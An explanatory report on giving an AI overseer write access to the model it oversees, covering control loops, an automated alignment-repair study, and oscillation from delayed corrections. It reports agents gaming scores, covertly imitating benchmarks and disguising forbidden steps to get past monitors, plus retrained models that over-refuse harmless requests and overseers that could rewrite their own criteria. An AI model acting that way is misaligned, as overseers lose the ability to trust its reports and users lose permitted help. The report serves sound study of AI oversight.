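# Risks of giving an AI overseer write access to the system it oversees

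## What write access is and how a correcting loop works

An AI overseer is an AI system that watches another AI system, the overseen model, and judges its behaviour. In the simplest arrangement, the overseer reads what the model has produced, flags what looks wrong, and leaves the repair to a person. Some designs let the overseer make the repair as well. An overseer has write access when it has permission to change the overseen model or anything that determines the model's behaviour, such as its instructions, filters, training data, training rewards, or weights (the billions of numbers from which the model computes its answers).

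An overseer with write access can put a mistaken repair into the model without anyone checking it first. If it could only report, its mistake would waste someone's time or, at worst, persuade them to make a bad repair. Write access also creates a correcting loop: the overseer measures the model's behaviour, judges it, chooses a change, applies the change and measures again. Each measurement after the first therefore comes from a model the overseer has already altered. Many of the risks of write access come from this loop rather than from any single judgement in it. Software engineers have been building loops like this for over twenty years.

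### The managing part and the managed part

Engineers call software self-adaptive when one part does the work and another monitors and modifies that part as it runs. *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, 2021) describes a health service that takes readings from patients at home and passes them to a medical analysis service, which may order new medication or raise an alarm. Several outside companies offer each of these services, and their prices and failure rates change over time. The managing part tracks those changes and switches between providers to keep failures under a set threshold at the lowest cost. It monitors only how well the managed part does its job and never deals with patients.

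Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) describe the same split between a managed part and its controller in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*. The managed part is an ordinary program that cannot adapt, and the controller turns it into a different program to fit different conditions. The adaptation logic is the rules or program the controller uses to decide when and how to do this. This description suits AI fairly well, since a retrained model is also a different program, even if it keeps its name.

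The standard form of the loop comes from IBM. By 2001 large computer installations needed more administrators than anyone could supply, so IBM proposed "autonomic computing", in which machines would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts the pupils and breathing without conscious attention. Healing is the closest of these four functions to what an AI overseer with write access does. In *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, Huebscher and McCann (2008) say that a repair must not harm the system further, for instance by adding new bugs or losing vital settings.

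IBM's 2003 reference model is called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. In a group of web servers, for example, sensors collect response times (monitor). The managing software compares these with the administrators' goals (analyse), works out how to correct any shortfall (plan), and acts through effectors, which might add a server or change a configuration setting (execute). All four steps draw on shared knowledge, which usually includes a model of the managed system's structure.

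Administrators can express what they want in several ways. An explicit rule might tell the manager to add servers when 95% of response times exceed two seconds and spare machines are available. A goal only states that responses should take less than two seconds, and the manager has to work out how to achieve that. Huebscher and McCann point out that goals sort every state into desirable or undesirable, so a manager that cannot reach a desirable state has no basis for choosing among the undesirable ones. A utility function avoids this problem by assigning a number to every state. An AI overseer that works from a written specification is closest to the manager with a goal, except that a language model does the planning, so much of its adaptation logic is not written down as rules.

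### The loop applied to an assistant that refuses requests

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose assistant, and an overseer adjusts how readily the assistant refuses requests. Let x be the assistant's deviation from the right setting, in points. At x = 0 it refuses what it should and helps with the rest. A positive x means that the assistant is too permissive: at x = +10 it might write working malware for anyone with a plausible story. A negative x means that it refuses too much, and at x = −10 it might turn away a nurse who asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. One way to get the number is to put 100 test requests to the assistant, count the ones it wrongly answered, and subtract the ones it wrongly refused. (An assistant that makes six mistakes in each direction also scores zero, which is a weakness of using a single figure at all.)

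Suppose x is +10. To monitor the assistant, the overseer collects a sample of conversations. In the analysis, it judges each answer, finds that x is +10, and looks for a cause; perhaps most of the bad answers came after users claimed to hold a professional licence. It then plans a remedy and its size. It could add a sentence to the instructions, tighten a filter, or train the model on a few hundred examples, in each case aiming to move x by −10. It executes the change, preferably between conversations. Weyns describes the same precaution in ordinary software, where engineers try to update a component only while it is idle. The overseer then measures again. The shared knowledge includes the company's specification of what to refuse, earlier versions of the assistant, and a record of past corrections and their effects.

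IBM's model doesn't fit this case perfectly. A clock measures a server's response time, but a model has to judge whether a refusal was wrong, and it can be mistaken. An engineer can estimate fairly well what adding one server will do, but it is much harder to predict how 300 training examples will change x, let alone everything else the assistant does. Engineers also have no description of a large language model comparable to the architectural models that IBM's managers could consult.

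In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a research plan from the organisation Transluce, Steinhardt (2026) proposes to fill that last gap by training an overseer on many experiments on one particular model, so that it learns to predict how that model behaves under a given intervention. Steinhardt uses the engineering term "actuators" for changing the prompt, altering the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while answering) and further training, and "sensors" for sampling the model's answers and reading its activations. The overseer is meant to answer people's questions about the model and provide code they can run to check the answers. However, a repair would use the same actuators, and an experiment becomes a correction as soon as the altered model goes into service.

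### How training changes a model

A language model acquires its general abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes the second stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. An assistant's readiness to refuse comes largely from this later training, so an overseer that retrains the assistant would intervene at this stage.

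Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, chosen set of examples. A developer pairs requests with the answers the model should give, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until those answers become more probable. To bring x down from +10, the developer would pair dangerous requests with refusals. Because the model uses the same weights for all its tasks, the adjustment can also change its answers to requests that look nothing like the examples.

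In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers instead of being given ready-made ones. Something gives each answer a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) writes that the leading companies use this method to teach models from human ratings how people like to communicate, and to have them practise programming, mathematics and computer use in virtual environments.

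With AI feedback, a model replaces the human raters. It compares two answers, or grades one against a written standard, and its preference or grade becomes the reward. A judgement can therefore become write access without anyone editing weights by hand. Steinhardt gives a short test for "sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). A judge model grades replies from 0 to 10, with and without a label marking the task as a safety evaluation, and the test looks for a gap of more than 1.5 points. Bad grading there gives the researcher a bad data point, but if a training run used the same grades as rewards, the judge's mistakes would be trained into the model.

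### Degrees of write access

The table lists permissions from the outside of the system inwards. The ratings are based on how each mechanism works, not on measurement, and may differ for a particular deployment.

| Permission | How fast it acts | How easily people can undo it | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | As fast as a person acts on the report | Nothing to undo | High: the report is the only output |
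| Pause or block | Seconds or less | Easily, though lost time stays lost | High: each block can leave a log entry |
| Edit instructions | From the next conversation | Easily: restore the old text | High for the wording, lower for its effects |
| Update filters | Minutes for a threshold, hours or more for a retrained filter | Easily: restore the old version | Medium: users see a refusal but not where it came from |
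| Choose training data or rewards | Hours to weeks, through the next training run | With difficulty: deleting the data does not delete what the model learned | Low: the cause may lie among thousands of examples |
| Change weights | Hours to days | Only wholesale: reload an earlier version | Low: it shows mainly in tests of behaviour |
| Change the criteria of judgement | At once for verdicts, gradually for the model | Easily for the text, with difficulty for corrections already made under it | Lowest: the overseer's own scores may look better |

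Blocking is a borderline case of write access. It stops an action but leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't affect how the model responds to the same request later. Anthropic has this kind of control on its main internal platform, where about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, according to Soni (2026) in the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. That is a little over 21,000 blocks, few enough for a small team to review afterwards.

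An assistant's system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. To lower x, the overseer might add a sentence telling the assistant not to accept a claimed licence as proof, and anyone can compare the old text with the new. Filters are separate programs that check a request before the model receives it, or an answer before the user does. They can be lists of rules or small trained models. A stricter filter lowers x for the whole product but leaves the model as permissive as before, so an overseer that tests the model directly will measure a different value of x from one that tests the product.

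When an overseer picks training data or sets rewards, someone else can still run the training and decide whether to release the result. An overseer with permission to change weights also controls the training run and puts the new version into service. In both cases, developers can return to an earlier version if they kept one, but they lose every good change made since, because they have no reliable way to remove one thing the system learned and keep the rest.

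An overseer with permission to change the criteria of judgement can alter its own side of the loop. Suppose it revises its definition of a wrong refusal, so that turning away the nurse now counts as correct. This moves the zero point of x, and later corrections pull the assistant towards the new zero while the measured x looks fine throughout. In Weyns's model, people start such changes. The health service's owners may alter the failure threshold while the system runs, and if they add a new goal, engineers have to update the managing part too. An overseer that can rewrite its own criteria has taken over the owners' role. To notice the change, people need a fixed reference, meaning a specification, test set or earlier model version that the overseer cannot alter.

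### Why developers grant it

Developers can withhold any of these permissions, but corrections will then be slower and take more staff time. The argument for speed predates language models. Huebscher and McCann cite NASA's deep-space probes, which must make some critical decisions alone because signals take so long to travel to Earth and back. An assistant in public use has a milder version of this problem. If a new trick for extracting dangerous answers spreads overnight, an overseer with write access to the assistant's instructions can respond before the staff arrive.

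Volume is probably the stronger reason. If people spent ten seconds checking each of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August, the work would occupy more than 17,000 of them full-time. The volume of code is also hard to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it was merging, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public site and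 missed the rest.

The company has since begun to publish regular figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people can oversee the agents' actions, and where the computing power goes. Soni reported that Anthropic estimates Claude leads 26% of that research and development, up from about 1% earlier in the year, and that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research as of August. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any of the work measured. Some of the work such agents do is safety research, including work by automated alignment researchers, which study how to make other models behave as intended.

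An outside assessment supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Readers cannot check much of this themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

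AI's share of the speed-up is also disputed. METR puts it at 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this extra power accounts for part of the progress. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by about 46%, and doubling compute alone raises it by about 37%.

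These figures cover both AI that builds systems and the controls that check its work, but they do not count overseers with permission to change a model. They matter for write access because people can inspect a smaller share of the work as its volume grows. Piper argues that people do not have enough attention to monitor all the AIs the companies hope to employ, that people will have to rely on AI to understand what happens in their own data centres, and that governments should therefore regulate the companies. A developer could accept the first two points and decide to grant write access, because an overseer that only reports still leaves people to read the reports and make the repairs.

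## How an AI diagnoses a fault in another model and retrains it

The closest published case of an AI using write access to correct another model is described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In that study, AI agents repeatedly retrained small language models with known faults, searching for a method that removed the fault. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) had given similar agents the open research question of how to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The August study instead gave the agents faults that developers already know how to measure.

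The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The overseen models were open models with two to seven billion weights, much weaker than Claude.

### Where the diagnosis comes from

In the August study, people did most of the diagnosis. They chose ten faults, defined each one as a specific behaviour, and picked three to five benchmarks (standard tests with a scoring rule) to measure it. Each agent received a briefing with the definition, the names of the benchmarks, the model's current score on each, and a one-line hint about what would raise that score.

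That left the agent to work out the cause. One of the faults was deception, which here means stating something the model "knows" to be false when a user applies pressure. The overseen model was Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The agent with the best method reasoned that such a model will name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked directly, but will say Sydney if the user offers a $200 tip for an answer they like, or puts the wrong city in a passage and asks the model to continue it. On this account, the model has the fact and the pressure changes only its answer. So the agent tried to make the model's answers independent of the pressure instead of teaching it the facts.

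Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an earlier agent that does more of the diagnosis itself. It starts from a single example of bad behaviour and works out how far the fault extends. The agent hypothesises which requests trigger the fault, generates 20 harmful requests matching the hypothesis and 20 harmless lookalikes, and measures how often the model fails on the harmful ones and wrongly refuses the harmless ones. It then varies the hypothesis slightly and tests again. After ten rounds, with five or six hypotheses in each, it fine-tunes the model on what it has found. On an outside benchmark, this cut the rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) in one seven-billion-weight model from 68% to 42%, with no clear loss of general ability.

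The same system reduced sycophancy much less in a second model. Training settings that suited the first model cut the second one's score on a test of general knowledge from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this drop by filling 85% of the training data with ordinary examples, but the rate of sycophantic answers then fell by only just over two percentage points. An overseer can't assume that the size of correction one model needs will be right for the next.

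### One round of correction

Before the agents in the August study started on a fault, four "librarian" agents searched the research literature and wrote a shared survey of methods already tried, with instructions for reproducing each one. Five agents then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped rising.

At the start of each round, the agent read the survey and the results so far, ranked a few candidate methods, and proposed its first choice in a short paper. The paper covered the reasoning, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system froze this text before training, so the agent could not adjust its explanation to fit the result.

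For deception, the winning proposal was to collect Gemma's answers to questions without any pressure, and then train it to give the same answers under pressure. The agent noticed that a model that learns to ignore whatever a user adds to a question may also ignore instructions such as "answer in one sentence". The agent therefore wrote pairs of examples that differed only in whether the planted statement was true, so that Gemma would learn to correct false statements and accept true ones. It also added examples in which Gemma had to follow a formatting instruction. The full training set had between 2,000 and 2,600 examples.

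Each method then needed approval from two monitors. The first, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or took training answers from the agent or another more powerful model. Without the rule about training answers, an agent could have taught the small model to imitate Claude, and the result would have been weak evidence about the method. The second monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Approval applied only to the exact version of the code that the monitors had reviewed.

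The method then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Agents could use nearly any technique, including fine-tuning, training the model to prefer one answer to another, and editing its activations. A separate evaluator loaded the new weights, ran the tests and returned only total scores. The operating system prevented the agents from reading the test questions, which were in a different user account. The agent then posted its score and code to a shared forum and leaderboard, where the other four agents could copy and extend the code. It started each new round from the original model.

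The agents therefore had the right to change weights but not the criteria of judgement.

### How the score works

Chen and colleagues measured success as "headroom closed", the share of the distance between the original model's score and a perfect score that a method covers. If benchmark scores run from 0 to 1:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.50 to 0.90 has closed 80% of its headroom. A negative figure means that it got worse. To combine the benchmarks for one fault, the evaluator took the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the three figures multiplied together. Here is an invented example:

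| Benchmark | Old score | New score | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 80% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.92 | 80% |
| C | 0.75 | 0.775 | 10% |

The ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If benchmark C had not moved at all, the ordinary average would still be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore can't score well by perfecting the model on two tests and neglecting the third. For example, the best sycophancy method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, but only 26% overall, so it must have closed less than a tenth on the remaining one.

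### What the agents achieved

The agents found a method that improved the model on every fault.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
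| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
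| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The models and benchmarks differ between rows, so the rows don't show which faults are harder to fix. Each figure is also the best of many noisy attempts, usually more than 150, which biases it upwards.

Most of the methods were refinements of published techniques. For sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents seem to have gained their advantage mainly by trying many variations and measuring each one.

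Chen and colleagues checked whether the repairs went beyond the benchmarks by using a held-out test for each fault, one that the agents never saw. The leading method beat the original model on all ten tests. The selected methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

These are good results, but a held-out test can fail to show that a repair is narrow. In a side experiment, the researchers scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's winner closed 71% of the headroom there, but 2% and −12% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. It closed 69% on a fourth, which is the main study's held-out test for prompt injection, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

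The researchers also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents scenarios and talks to the model under test for several turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every fault and at almost every conversation length.

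The improvement varied a lot. On prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to a perfect 1, which is close to the 79% of headroom closed on the benchmarks. On deception, Gemma's rating in conversation fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way, although the same method had closed 82% of the benchmark headroom. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the models had learned all they could from the benchmarks or that such small models could not get much safer, but they did not run experiments to test which was right.

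### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method under the same rules. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPU, while a researcher cost $150 an hour.

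The researchers acknowledge that the contest was unfair to the human participants, who never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents had well over a hundred tries on most faults. The geometric mean makes this worse, because a sound idea that doesn't improve one benchmark scores zero, and a person who could see that result might fix the idea in an afternoon. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero.

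Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the headroom on deception, while the people closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

A fairer test compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. The two groups did about equally well, which is better evidence that the agents did not need human guidance, at least after people had defined the fault and built the tests.

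### Side effects and rejected methods

The evaluator disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check was weak because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the evaluator would reject the method. All ten winning methods reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method for reward hacking also lowered the model's mathematics score by ten points.

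Anthropic's summary says that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, which overstates the result. In a revised version of the paper, retitled more modestly *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the researchers changed "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it.

Refusal was the most revealing side effect. In two further experiments, twelve agents spent a week retraining a model with 32 billion weights, and another twelve did the same with a model of 72 billion. They tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once, using Petri to score the results. The researchers expected the agents to find easy ways to make a model look safe, so they added more checks. They rejected any model that produced babble (in which a judge finds nothing harmful), showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, became significantly worse on any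 of the ten harms, or refused more harmless requests than before.

Of 340 versions of the smaller model, 73 failed a check, 69 of them because they refused too much. The highest safety score, 48%, came from a version that failed, while the best version that passed scored 22%. The failed version was safer on nine of the ten harms, largely because it refused more requests. The agents could quickly correct a model that refused too little if it was acceptable for the model to end up refusing too much.

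Even the winner barely passed the check. Its average rating for needless refusal was 1.047, above the limit of 1.024, and it passed only because the lower end of its margin of error touched the limit. We should expect this from a search that keeps the highest-scoring version that passes. Developers who set such a limit should assume that the overseer will go as far as the limit and the measurement error allow.

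### A weaker model corrects a stronger one

In the main experiments, a strong model corrected weak ones. Developers may eventually want the reverse, with each generation of AI correcting a more capable successor, so Chen and colleagues tried a small version of that. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to correct, one that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet was only slightly less capable, scoring 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while the early Opus scored 158.

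Sonnet had narrower write access than the agents in the main study, since it could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72%.

A developer could easily read too much into those two numbers. Sonnet's 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, measured on the same audit it was optimising against. The early Opus had also received some training on alignment-related data before Sonnet retrained it. Anthropic describes the winning data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure, but that procedure has to prepare a model for everything its users might do, while Sonnet only had to address ten known faults. The result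 does show that an overseer can substantially change the behaviour of a slightly more capable model with only a few thousand examples. Whether that is encouraging or rather alarming depends on whether the overseer is right about what needs fixing.

The study didn't directly measure how much the narrower permission limited the improvement in Opus, but a side experiment on sycophancy in a small model gives some indication. Agents that could choose only the data for ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the headroom, while agents that could also change the method closed 26%. When the data-only agents could also train the model to stay close to the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 19%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes don't mean much, but the gap is large.

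### Cheating by the agents

After each run, the researchers had AI monitors read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. They confirmed attempts in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise in the scoring would raise its score. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark while trying to keep the monitor from noticing. In eight, an agent disguised a forbidden step to get past the reviewer. Some records fall into more than one group.

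None of this affected the reported results much. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. But the scan ran after the search ended, so until then a dishonest entry could stay on the leaderboard, where other agents could copy its code.

The 2.4% counts only the attempts that the monitors caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehavior in its reasoning, but the company warns that future models may not. Some of the agents tried to mislead the monitor whose approval they needed before they could change the model, even though nobody had trained them to deceive and they had nothing to gain except a higher place on a leaderboard.

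### Faults without a good test

The study is strong evidence that an AI can find a useful correction with few resources when people have already defined the fault and can measure it quickly in several ways. Chen and colleagues name three ways the approach could fail elsewhere.

A fault may be new, or so rare that nobody has built a benchmark for it. The agents would then have no score to improve. The researchers propose training a model to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier generations, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new fault into a full test.

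Some corrections may also be slow to test. The agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train. But some faults may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and an overseer would need many such runs to learn whether a correction had helped. Abilities are often easier to test, so they could improve faster than overseers can correct faults.

The researchers also expect that a more determined agent could cheat more effectively than these agents did, for instance by tampering with the scoring or choosing which runs to report.

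They picked measurable faults partly because *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that when people have to judge the work, automated researchers may make systematic errors that nobody detects. The first version of the August paper answered that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decided whether a fix worked. The revised version refers only to benchmarks and evaluations chosen in advance. The change is justified because language models, which are also fallible, did the grading in some of the benchmarks and in every audit.

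Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would often want to do. Their main experiments also did not test repeated correction. Every method started from the original model in each round, so the 150 rounds were separate attempts at a first correction, and a bad correction could not damage the next one. An overseer of a working assistant would usually have to correct a model that it had already changed.

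## Oscillation: why corrections overshoot

An overseer that repeatedly corrects the same model can do harm even when each of its judgements is right. If its corrections are too large or respond to outdated evidence, the model swings from one side of its target to the other. Control engineers have long known when such swings die away and when they grow. Most of their findings apply to AI overseers, with some important exceptions.

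### What control engineers check

Litoiu, Shaw and colleagues (2017) argue in *What Can Control Theory Teach Us About Assurances in Self-Adaptive Software Systems?* that people who build self-adaptive software should ask the questions control engineers ask, even when the software is too complicated for control theory's mathematics. IBM's MAPE-K loop has a planning step, but it doesn't require designers to ask how large a change should be or how quickly the system will respond.

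A loop is stable if its corrections bring the system towards the target over time, and unstable if it keeps overcorrecting by amounts that never shrink. Overshoot is the distance the system travels past the target. Settling time is how long the system takes to come close to the target and stay there. Steady-state error is the distance that remains after that.

*Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* (Cámara, Weyns and colleagues, 2020) defines stability and settling time exactly. A system is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of its target stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if the remaining distance also shrinks to zero. The settling time for a band of width ε is the earliest moment after which the system never leaves the band, and it is infinite if no such moment exists.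 Under this definition, a stable system may never reach its target, which is not how software engineers usually use the word "stable".

Software engineers also need a definition of stability that a program can check. Caldas, Ghzouli and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Mapping Control Theory and Software Engineering Properties using Specification Patterns*, express stability as "eventually always", meaning that at some point the system enters a band around its target and never leaves. They tested this property on the code of a cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car in front. It held when the car started at a safe distance and when it recovered from an unsafe one, but failed when the car started ten metres behind a much slower one and could not recover.

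"Eventually always" is a weak requirement because it puts no limit on what happens before the system settles. An assistant could spend six months swinging between writing malware and refusing everything, then settle, and still pass. An overseer therefore needs a separate limit on overshoot.

### Gain and delay

Let x again be the assistant's deviation from the right refusal setting, in points, with positive values meaning too permissive. In each round the overseer subtracts a fixed multiple of the deviation it has measured, but the measurement is some rounds old:

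x(t+1) = x(t) − K·x(t−d)

K is the gain, the size of the correction relative to the error x, and d is the delay in rounds. With no delay, the equation becomes x(t+1) = (1 − K)·x(t). A gain of 1 removes the whole error in one round, and 0.5 halves it. A gain of 1.5 takes x from 10 to −5 and then to 2.5, so it overshoots but still settles. At K = 2, x alternates between 10 and −10 indefinitely, and above 2 the swings grow.

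To find the limit for longer delays, try a solution of the form x(t) = z^t, where z is the factor by which x changes each round. Substituting this and dividing by z^(t−d) gives

z^(d+1) − z^d + K = 0

Some solutions for z are complex numbers, and these correspond to swings. The size of z determines whether the swing shrinks (below 1) or grows (above 1), so the loop is stable when every solution has a size below 1. At the edge of stability, the largest solution has a size of exactly 1 and can be written as z = cos θ + i·sin θ. The equation then requires K = z^d·(1 − z). Because K is a positive real number, the angles on the right must cancel, which first happens at θ = π/(2d+1). The size of 1 − z is 2·sin(θ/2), so the loop is stable for

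0 < K < 2·sin(π/(4d+2)) = 2·cos(dπ/(2d+1))

There is also a lower limit below which the system approaches its target without swinging back and forth. For a delay of d rounds, where d is at least 1, that limit is d^d/(d+1)^(d+1). *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) uses this known result as a starting point.

| Delay in rounds | Swings die away if K is below | No oscillation if K is at most |
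|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

A delay of one round halves the largest stable gain and cuts the largest gain that avoids overshoot to a quarter. A gain of 1 is perfect without delay, but with this delay the system never settles.

Suppose x is 10 in both of the first two rounds and d = 1. The table shows how the assistant behaves under four gains.

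| Round | K = 0.1 | K = 0.25 | K = 0.8 | K = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | −6 | −14 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 3.13 | −7.6 | −11.6 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 1.88 | −2.8 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 5.59 | 1.09 | 3.28 | 19.12 |

With K = 0.8, the first correction brings x down to 2, which is nearly right. But the overseer's newest evidence is from round 2, when x was still 10, so it subtracts another 8. By the time it has evidence that the assistant refuses too much, x is −7.6 and the nurse can't get an answer about painkillers. The swings die away, each about 30% smaller than the last. With K = 1.2, they grow by roughly 10% a round. In both cases, the overseer's measurements are accurate, and each correction is in the right direction for the evidence it has.

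The large gain doesn't make the assistant settle sooner. With K = 0.8, the assistant takes until round 22 to stay within one point of the target, compared with round 8 for K = 0.25. A much smaller gain, K = 0.1, also takes until round 22.

This equation also describes a delay in the training of neural networks. When many machines train one network in parallel, some compute their updates from an old copy of the weights. In *At Stability's Edge*, Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019) derived the same limit for this case, with K equal to the learning rate (the size of each update) times the sharpness of the loss curve. They trained an image classifier until it settled on a solution, then introduced delays and tried larger learning rates to see when it would leave that solution. The largest safe learning rate fell in inverse proportion to the delay, as the formula predicts. Neural networks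 are far from linear, so this is good evidence that the limit is useful beyond linear systems. However, the experiment tested single updates to weights, not an overseer's judgements about behaviour.

### What the linear model leaves out

Although the equation treats K as the overseer's choice, in practice the effective gain depends on both the change the overseer chooses and how strongly the model responds. If the overseer aims for K = 0.8 and the model responds 1.5 times as strongly as expected, the real gain is 1.2 and the loop is unstable. Such an error is quite plausible, since Zhang and colleagues found that training settings that suited one model badly damaged another.

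*Understanding and Auto-Adjusting Performance-Related Configurations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) presents SmartConf, a library that adjusts the settings of server software while it runs. SmartConf first measures how the software responds to a setting and estimates how far that measurement could be off. If the true response could be Δ times the expected one, and Δ is above 2, SmartConf corrects only 2/Δ of the error each time. When Δ is 4, it corrects half. This follows from the limit of 2 for a loop without delay, because the fraction corrected times Δ can't exceed that limit. With one round of delay the limit is 1, so the same reasoning would allow a correction of only a quarter.

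Measurements are also noisy. If the overseer tests the assistant on 100 requests, chance alone can easily shift the result by three points, and the overseer will correct for that shift too. If d = 1 and each measurement has an independent error of typically three points, the assistant keeps fluctuating around the target, by about 4.8 points at K = 0.8 and about 1.3 points at K = 0.25.

Real swings can't grow for ever either. An assistant that refuses every request can't refuse more, so an unstable loop would end up swinging between extremes. The model also has only one x and one loop, whereas real overseers would adjust many behaviours at once and several loops could disturb one another. Real delays also vary, but when Giladi and colleagues drew the delay at random from two distributions, they found numerically that the safe step still shrinks in proportion as the average delay grows.

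A more serious objection is that a capable overseer could account for the delay. It keeps a record of its corrections, so in round 3 it could work out that the evidence from round 2 predates the last change, and allow for the effect it expects that change to have had. If it can predict the effect exactly, the delay does no damage. Control engineers have used controllers of this kind since the 1950s. But the overseer then relies on its forecast of what a few hundred training examples will do to the model, and where the forecast is poor, much of the problem returns. Whether a capable overseer avoids oscillation therefore depends mostly on how well it can predict the effects of its own corrections, and only partly on how well it judges behaviour.

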